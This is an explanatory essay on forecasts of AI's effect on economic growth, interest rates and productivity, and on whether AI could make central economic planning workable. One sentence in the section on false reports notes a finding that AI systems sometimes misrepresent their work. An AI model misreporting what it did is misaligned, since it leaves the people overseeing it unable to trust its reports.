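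Leaving free services out of GDP seems to have understated growth only slightly so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free digital content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. Other estimates are somewhat larger. Erdil and Besiroglu also find little sign of consistent bias when statisticians revise early GDP figures, and they expect statistical agencies to adapt if growth accelerates sharply. But the existing estimates for free content cover things like search engines and online encyclopedias. The understatement could be much larger if people used AI at home in place of a large share of paid services, such as tutoring and legal advice.

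A new data centre adds to investment during construction, before it does any useful work, whereas companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effect on productivity.

Binder measures physical output instead of GDP, because prices would change so much in an automated economy. If machines became almost free, a thousandfold increase in their number might add little to GDP. But physical output is a poor measure of welfare, since a country could double it every year by building drones without making its people richer.

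## What economists, forecasters and the data say

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to an economy that doubles every year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. But even people who assume the same AI capabilities can disagree widely about growth.

### One formula with different inputs

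In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over ten years. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrived at about 0.7 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both used one formula:

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour share

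If labour on a task makes up 1 percent of all costs, and AI makes that labour 27 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.27 percent less. The formula adds up these savings across tasks.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
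| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but together the inputs produce a tenfold difference. The share of exposed tasks matters most. If Acemoglu had set that share at 60 percent and kept his other inputs, he would have got a gain of 2 percent over the decade. He thought most exposed tasks were of low value or beyond what AI could do reliably.

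Both estimates describe the AI of 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The MIT Stone Center has since added the inputs that Korinek and colleagues chose for Anthropic's three scenarios in 2026. These inputs give 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year up to 2030. The lowest is above Acemoglu's figure, and the highest is three times Aghion and Bunel's.

Gains from actual use are also catching up with the lower estimate. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of workers' tasks in mid-2026, and assume that people used it about one time in ten when they did those tasks. With their middle assumption about savings, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years.

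The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task in the economy at no cost, a labour share of 60 percent would limit the gain to 60 percent, or less than 5 percent a year over a decade. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research. A low result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do most human work.

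### What surveyed experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the paper, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded it.

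Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, at the same cost and reliability as people:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

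Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Even so, the median economist expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent average of 2.4 percent. The table shows median forecasts, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
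| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists were less cautious than they seem. Their 2.5 percent forecast for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts. Under rapid progress, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. In the same scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent.

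Still, 3.5 percent is strikingly low for an economy where AI surpassed people at most tasks more than 15 years earlier. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid AI progress would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than economists already expect. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, AI could produce that gain by making just a fifth of all work free, even if none of the displaced workers moved to other tasks.

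Economists mostly explained their forecasts by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but weaker ones to expect slow growth two decades later. Karger and colleagues concede that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have anchored people to the past. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, though weighting the economists' answers by experience and region hardly changed the results.

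Medians also leave out small chances of extreme outcomes. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth has a median forecast of 2 percent but a mean forecast of 4.8 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for rapid progress, they found a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the late 2040s.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

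The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

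The calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two was more likely counted as disagreement about economics. That probably matters little, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A bigger problem is that "rapid" covers everything from AI that barely surpasses people at most tasks to AI far beyond them, so two economists could agree on the label while imagining very different AI. Still, the result shows that most of these economists would not expect explosive growth even if they were convinced that AI progress would be rapid.

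The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were about the same. AI has progressed a lot since then, and by late 2026 it had more or less reached the slow scenario for 2030 in software, though not in robotics.

The groups differed more over policy than over growth. Retraining for displaced workers was popular with all of them and had the support of 72 percent of economists. Only 14 percent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month had the support of 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public. Economists gave the job guarantee the least support of the six policies even though they expected it to bring the most people into the labour force, so their preferences did not simply follow the effects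 they expected on output or employment.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead built a model that converts assumptions about AI into economic outcomes for 2030, without attaching probabilities to the results. All five authors wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute and used Claude as a research and writing assistant. The institute is part of Anthropic, which develops Claude and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

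This version of the task model has an elasticity of 0.5 across tasks. AI can affect only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of US workers. AI spreads one piece of work at a time, so a law firm might use AI to review one contract and a person to review the next. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all workers' tasks and people use it on those tasks 60 percent of the time, so it is involved in 30 percent of all work.

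| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
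| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but total factor productivity is only 13 percent higher. Much of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger, an estimate that assumes investors can expand it quickly. If capital were much harder to expand, GDP would be only 21 percent higher. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

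The economy would be much larger, but workers would receive 45 percent of it, leaving their total income only half a percent higher than without AI. Wages would be 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in other occupations, where labour would have become relatively scarce.

The 15 percent growth rate may not last. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves towards fixed ceilings, and in the extreme scenario 2030 falls on a steep part of those curves. They don't extend the model beyond 2030, largely because it leaves out robots.

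AI also contributes surprisingly little through research in the model. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas keep getting harder to find. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. Their model omits the feedback between research and automation that produces a growth explosion in Korinek's model with Davidson and Halperin.

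Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Self-improvement is therefore built into the assumption that AI is very capable in 2030, and the model only calculates how such AI would affect the economy. People who doubt that research can accelerate have reason to doubt the scenario's inputs, even though its measured research effect is tiny.

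The model leaves out government policy, recessions, financial crises and catastrophes. It also omits changes in total demand, both from unemployed people spending less and from data centre construction. Reviewers disagreed about which scenario was least realistic. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme one was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

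### The same public, two very different forecasts

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

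In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public forecast growth of 2.4 percent. The samples and dates differ, and the survey asked for a five-year average while the model gives growth in a single year. But much of the gap probably comes from the method. People asked directly about GDP tend to start from past growth, whereas the model's figure comes from multiplying respondents' beliefs about AI, with no check on whether they find the total plausible.

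Neither number is obviously the better forecast. Korinek and colleagues could run the model only for the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent extra GDP. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### Forecasts from AI companies, and a bet

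The best-known forecasts from the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, which is close to the company's extreme scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in his essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

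Such people may know more than outsiders about what the next models can do, but they also gain when investors believe them. Their views are not typical of the AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues. Even assuming rapid AI progress, those specialists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 5.3 percent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

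Some people on each side of this debate have bet money on their views. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of one such bet, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person (counting only humans) rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

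At those odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bet shows only that one side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower, so 20 percent is not a joint forecast. MacAskill's side may need a chance well above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, because they would collect in a world where most people with investments were already much richer. This point is weaker in MacAskill's case because his winnings would go to charity. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

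Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win its bet in 2030. An older bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, requires much faster growth but allows more time. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether world output or world energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

### What interest rates imply

Bond markets offer a test with far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The argument runs as follows:

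1. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
2. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save.
3. If enough investors held either belief, lenders would be scarce and long-term real interest rates would be high.
4. Long-term real rates are low.
5. So either transformative AI is unlikely for decades, or markets are badly wrong.

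A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent a year, γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. With growth of 2 percent, a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate from 3 to 5 percent.

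The test is good at ruling out confident predictions of explosive growth, but much worse at ruling out a moderate chance of it. Suppose investors are certain growth will be 2 percent for ten years and 10 percent for the following 20. A 30-year bond should then pay about 8.3 percent a year. If they give that future a 20 percent chance and otherwise expect 2 percent growth throughout, the bond should pay about 3.6 percent, only 0.6 percentage points more than without AI. A bond's payout is worth least in the future where everyone is rich, so that future has little effect on its price. Such a small change would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

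The third premise is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Faster growth could lower the safe interest rate if its benefits were risky and unevenly shared. People who feared losing their wages to AI, for example, might save more and prefer safe assets. Low bond yields would then be weak evidence against transformative AI.

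Long-term yields rose in 2026, and a Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might finally be responding to AI spending, but acknowledged that oil prices had also pushed up inflation. Large investment in data centres can also raise interest rates by increasing demand for loans, even if AI never makes anyone richer. In a February 2026 Clark Center poll reported in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60 percent of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a similar debate among Federal Reserve policymakers.

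### US growth and productivity in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Quarterly growth had varied widely before that, from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 percent in the last quarter of that year.

AI investment grew very fast. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, according to the first estimate, business investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37 percent and investment in software at nearly 10 percent. But American companies import much of this equipment. If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and US GDP doesn't change.

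Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that these two effects were about the same size in the third quarter. The direct contribution of AI hardware and software to growth was therefore close to zero. This estimate excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, and anything people produced using AI.

Productivity is a better measure of AI's effect on the rest of the economy. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised that to 4.9 percent on 8 December, the highest rate since 2020. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent.

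| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has returned to roughly its long-run average after a weak decade. The period of faster growth starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not estimate AI's share. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists and policymakers still expect AI spending to produce significant gains.

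The mid-2026 readings from Korinek and colleagues allow a rough guess at AI's contribution to recent productivity growth. If AI had raised total factor productivity by about 0.3 percent, all of it in the previous two years, it would have added about 0.15 percentage points a year, a small part of that growth. The guess could easily be too low, because their measure of which tasks AI affects dates from late 2025 and leaves out tasks where people used it only occasionally.

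In the same release, workers' share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The labour share also falls in Anthropic's scenarios, but it had been falling for decades before companies adopted AI. Growth figures cannot yet show which of the three scenarios is closest to the truth, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

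## Whether AI could plan an economy

People now decide what to produce mostly by responding to market prices, which central planning would replace with instructions. Since 1920, economists have argued over whether planners could make these decisions sensibly, in what they call the socialist calculation debate.

AI has revived the dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning, posted an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

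Critics of planning have raised three objections. Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not compare costs. Friedrich Hayek argued that they could not collect the knowledge they needed. Other critics point out that planners may not want good outcomes, and that people may lie to them.

### Comparing costs without market prices

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, quote Mises at length before rejecting his argument. It runs roughly as follows:

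1. People can make almost anything in several ways, each of which uses different amounts of materials, machines and labour.
2. To find the cheapest way, they have to add up unlike things in a common unit.
3. Money prices provide that unit, but machines and materials have market prices only if separate owners trade them.
4. If the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody trades them.
5. So planners cannot tell which method is cheapest.

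Mises accepted that a lone farmer could choose between grazing and hunting without prices, because one person can see all the consequences. His example of a harder case was building a railway. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling stresses that Mises thought only that socialist planners could not calculate rationally, not that socialism itself was impossible.

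In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods in surplus. By 1967 he thought even this was unnecessary. "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer," Lange wrote, and the answer would come in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that was prone to booms and slumps.

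Lange also conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that consumer markets would still have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

### A plan for two goods

A small example shows what such equations can do. Suppose an economy makes only power and steel. Each unit of power uses up 0.2 units of power and 0.4 units of steel. Each unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of power and 0.1 units of steel. After all these uses, people want 100 units of power and 50 units of steel left over. The total outputs, x₁ of power and x₂ of steel, must satisfy:

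x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 100

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 50

The solution is 175 units of power and 133.3 units of steel. Production uses 75 units of the power (35 to make power and 40 to make steel) and 83.3 units of the steel, which leaves exactly 100 units of power and 50 units of steel.

A computer can also reach the answer in rounds. Producing the 100 and 50 units takes 35 units of power and 45 of steel, producing those inputs takes another 20.5 and 18.5, and so on. Each round adds about half as much as the last, so after ten rounds the totals are within 0.1 of the exact answer.

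The calculation takes both the technology and people's wants as given. Someone has to know that each unit of steel takes 0.3 units of power, and that people want 50 units of steel. If they actually want 60, the correct totals are 180 and 146.7, but the equations can't show that the figure of 50 was wrong.

The equations also assume there is only one way to make each good. Suppose a second method of making steel needs only 0.1 units of power but 0.3 units of steel. Suppose also that each unit of power takes one unit of river water to produce, and each unit of steel takes one hour of skilled labour.

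| Method of making steel | Water needed | Hours of labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 175 | 133.3 |
| Second | 144.2 | 153.8 |

The second method saves 30.8 units of water but takes 20.5 more hours of labour, so it is better only if a unit of water is worth more than two thirds of an hour. This is a small example of Mises's problem, since planners can't choose a method without knowing what water is worth in labour.

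A planner could also calculate that number without a market. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within given limits, and according to *Programming the USSR* he imagined using it for the whole country. If the economy has 160 units of water and about 143 hours of labour, the best plan makes roughly half of the steel by each method. One more unit of water would then save exactly two thirds of an hour of labour. Economists call such a value a shadow price.

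Mises's objection therefore fails if planners know all the relevant facts and can do the calculation. Cottrell and Cockshott propose a simpler unit of cost, the total labour that goes into each good. In this example, planners who counted only labour would always favour the first method, however scarce water became, unless they limited the use of water separately.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) uses formal logic to defend Mises. It proves that a version of his problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every possible economy and goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. But planners need a good plan for only one economy. Similarly, it has been proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can often tell for the programs they write.

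### How much computing a whole economy needs

Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long it would take to solve equations like those for power and steel for 10 million goods, roughly the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy. They assumed a mid-1980s supercomputer running 200 million instructions a second. The largest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion operations a second. The last column shows how long the same calculations would take if a program could use all that speed.

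| Method | Mid-1980s supercomputer | A billion billion instructions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1.5 million years | 3 hours |
| 20 rounds, checking every possible input | 3 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 rounds, checking only inputs actually used | 17 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |

The last method is so fast because each product directly uses perhaps a hundred others, not all 10 million.

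The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied to an earlier version of this argument in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012). He points out that adding up the inputs a plan needs is much easier than choosing the plan. In the example, adding up the inputs gives the figures 175 and 133.3 but does not determine which of the two ways of making steel to use.

A few weeks earlier, Shalizi (2012) had estimated the difficulty of the harder problem in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. He started from an estimate that the Soviet economy of 1983 had 12 million products, and generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a linear programming problem with that many variables in one second. But planners must treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion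 variables.

With the best methods Shalizi knew of, the time needed to compute a plan grows with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A plan with a thousand times as many variables therefore takes about 30 billion times as long. If the smaller plan took one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

Computers and algorithms have both improved since then. The largest supercomputers are roughly ten million times as fast as a good desktop was in 2012. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) also notes that a linear programming method from 2019 weakens Shalizi's estimate. In theory, its running time grows with the number of variables to the power of about 2.37. The table applies these improvements to Shalizi's problem, and to a version that also plans for a thousand separate dates.

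| Method and computer | 12 billion variables | 12 trillion variables |
|---|---|---|
| Shalizi's method, 2012 desktop | 1,000 years | 32 trillion years |
| Shalizi's method, ten million times faster | 53 minutes | 3 million years |
| 2019 method, 2012 desktop | 5 months | 5 million years |
| 2019 method, ten million times faster | 1 second | 6 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume that thousands of processors can share the work perfectly, which Shalizi doubts for economic problems, and that the 2019 method is as fast in practice as in theory. But even if the calculation took a hundred times longer than the estimated 53 minutes, it would finish in less than four days. The thousand-year estimate is out of date, although a sufficiently detailed plan could still be too much for any computer to calculate.

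Fixed costs pose a different problem because they create all-or-nothing choices. An airline, for example, must pay for a whole flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk even if it carries one passenger. No general method can quickly find the best plan for an economy full of such choices. Ova considers this the strongest part of the computing objection. But markets don't find the best plan either, as Shalizi acknowledges, so a planner would only have to find a better plan than markets do.

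Electricity grids already use central calculation of this kind. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a reply to Sandbu, describes how US grid operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, by place and time of day. A program then calculates which power stations should run. The calculation includes all-or-nothing choices, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes.

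The calculation is done centrally, but its inputs come from many separate companies, which have money at stake in what they offer. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) makes the same distinction for auctions, where an auctioneer computes the winner from valuations that only the bidders know. A planner with a fast computer would still need some equivalent of those bids.

### Knowledge that is local, unspoken or not yet created

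According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), the main point of Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society" is that useful knowledge is spread across many people, tied to their situations, and often out of date before anyone could collect it. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to explain it. For example, a machine operator may hear that a bearing is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound.

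Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users buy less, without needing to know whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a new use for tin. Hayek also thought that competition creates knowledge, because nobody knows the cheapest way to make something until rivals have tried different methods.

Even some supporters of planning take the knowledge objection seriously. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) argues for planning in physical quantities and says that computation is no longer the obstacle, but it calls the objection "very valid" because a planner might not know what to compute.

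*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compared a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner's average score for harm, which combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other losses, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market. But the outcome depended heavily on who had the information. The program gave the planner the full table of what each industry needs, while the market's firms made no use of it. In addition, about 40 percent of industries in a typical run had no firm. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these flaws, and the result provides almost no evidence about real economies.

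Supporters of AI planning think AI could gather much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind. Sandbu, quoted in Streetwise Professor, expects AI to outperform prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, made a similar prediction about big data. Conversable Economist pairs it with a reply from the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who think Ma repeats Lange's mistake of treating the economy as a mathematical problem with known data.

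Tacit knowledge is probably the weakest part of Hayek's objection when applied to advanced AI. Language models learned grammar and style from examples, although most speakers could not write down the rules they follow. AI could similarly learn what a failing bearing sounds like, given enough recordings.

If robots did the operator's job, the knowledge would be in the robots instead of a person's head. A company could copy what one robot had learned onto every other robot of the same type, which it can't do with an experienced worker's knowledge. Automating work would therefore move a lot of local knowledge into systems that a planner could read, even if nobody could put that knowledge into words.

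In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, the economist Sinclair Davidson (2024) argues that this would still not be enough. He writes that AI can process information, but some knowledge arises only when people act in a market. His case rests partly on the claim that AI can't apply what it knows to new situations as people can. That claim is much weaker now that AI produces new mathematics and often finishes long software tasks on its own. These advances have weakened his other claim less, that some knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices.

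A related objection, raised by Streetwise Professor, is that if AI allocated resources, the purchases it was supposed to learn from would never happen. If a planner sends steel to factories by instruction, nobody bids for steel, so there is no new evidence of what it is worth to them. The planner could still learn what consumers like by keeping shops with prices, as Lange wanted. If it also let factories bid for steel and machines, it would be running a market.

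Planning for wants that people haven't formed yet is even harder. Before smartphones existed, people could not have said how many they wanted. AI could show people designs and predict their reactions, but it would have little past behaviour to go on for a new kind of product.

The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik makes a broader version of this point in an article summarised in INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026). She asks whether a model trained on pre-2008 market data could have predicted that year's financial crisis. It's a fair question, but most investors didn't predict the crisis either. A planner's AI could also run experiments instead of relying only on old data.

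A planner might lack a variety of opinions about which experiments to run. Suppose that 99 percent of investors think a new battery design is hopeless. An inventor who can approach 200 investors with independent opinions has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one who will pay for a trial. A single planner with the majority view would turn it down. A planner could deliberately fund ideas it expected to fail, but it would have to keep doing so after most of them did fail. In an October 2026 lecture, announced in STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), Evgeny Morozov likewise argued that the debate over planning had moved from calculation to creativity and experiment.

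This advantage of markets depends on investors judging independently, which AI could undermine. If all 200 investors took advice from the same AI model, they might all reject the battery.

Other people's use of AI would also make the economy harder to predict. Firms could use it to design products faster and to find gaps in the plan's rules, so the planner would have to model systems about as capable as its own. Technology would also change faster. An economy growing by 30 percent a year might soon make steel in a different way, making last year's figure for the power required useless. Markets run by people would also struggle to keep up, so this is a stronger argument for using AI in many places than for keeping it out.

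### False reports and the planner's own goals

The two-good plan also shows what happens when people lie. Suppose the steelworks' managers say that each unit of steel needs 0.4 units of power instead of 0.3, to be sure of having enough. The solution to the equations is then 196 units of power and 143 of steel. The steelworks receive 57 units of power when 43 would do, and the economy makes about 21 units of power and 10 of steel more than anyone needs. The equations still balance, so the planner sees nothing wrong.

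Ova argues that planning needs both enough computing and truthful reports, and that better algorithms solve only the computing problem. AI could help check reports by reading meters, watching production and comparing similar factories. This would improve on human inspectors, but managers could also use AI to write more convincing false reports. If AI managed a steelworks, its honesty would depend on how developers had trained it, and Chan and colleagues found that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work.

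Economists have designed rules that give people a reason to report honestly what something is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose that three factories value a machine at 100, 80 and 60. If they all bid honestly, the first gets the machine for 80. If the second bids 110 instead, it wins but pays 100 for a machine worth 80 to it, and so loses 20.

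But the rule works only if the factory bears that loss. If the state always covers factories' losses, managers can bid whatever they like. A planner who wants honest reports therefore has to let factories keep some gains and bear some losses, as they would in a market.

Even with honest reports, the planner needs a goal. Shalizi notes that someone has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and make similar trade-offs among millions of other goods. Voters could choose between summaries of plans, but officials would then fill in the details according to their own preferences. AI could instead fill in the details by asking every citizen what they want, but it could not discover from the answers whose wants should count for more when they conflict.

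Markets also reflect a choice of values, because they respond only to wants that people can pay for. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that if AI could do most human work, societies could allocate resources by need through universal public services. Many countries already do this for schools and some health care. Extending it to the whole economy would give enormous power to whoever decided what counts as a need.

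Daron Acemoglu considers a planner's power a more serious problem than calculation. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that the cause was not miscalculation, since Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. With AI, a planner with the same aims could have taken even more.

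Acemoglu also doubts that AI can collect all the knowledge Hayek had in mind, which "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". He uses Hayek's argument against big technology companies too. If a few of them control the AI models that most people rely on, information becomes centralised even without central planning. Acemoglu concludes that keeping it decentralised may require more regulation, although people have often used Hayek's work to argue for less.

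### Soviet planning and Chile's Cybersyn

The Soviet economy is the longest test of central planning, but it did not test planning by computer. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016) describes planners who balanced targets by hand, and quotes a researcher who spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the first Soviet input-output table, built in 1960, covered only 157 products in an economy with millions.

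AI might have prevented some Soviet failures. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) describes factories that stood idle because they lacked a single part. Better calculation would have helped less with the incentives, which could reward a manager more for making ten million defective products than for making 9,999,999 that worked. The Soviet experience is therefore weak evidence about what AI could calculate, but better evidence that people will respond to whatever the planner measures.

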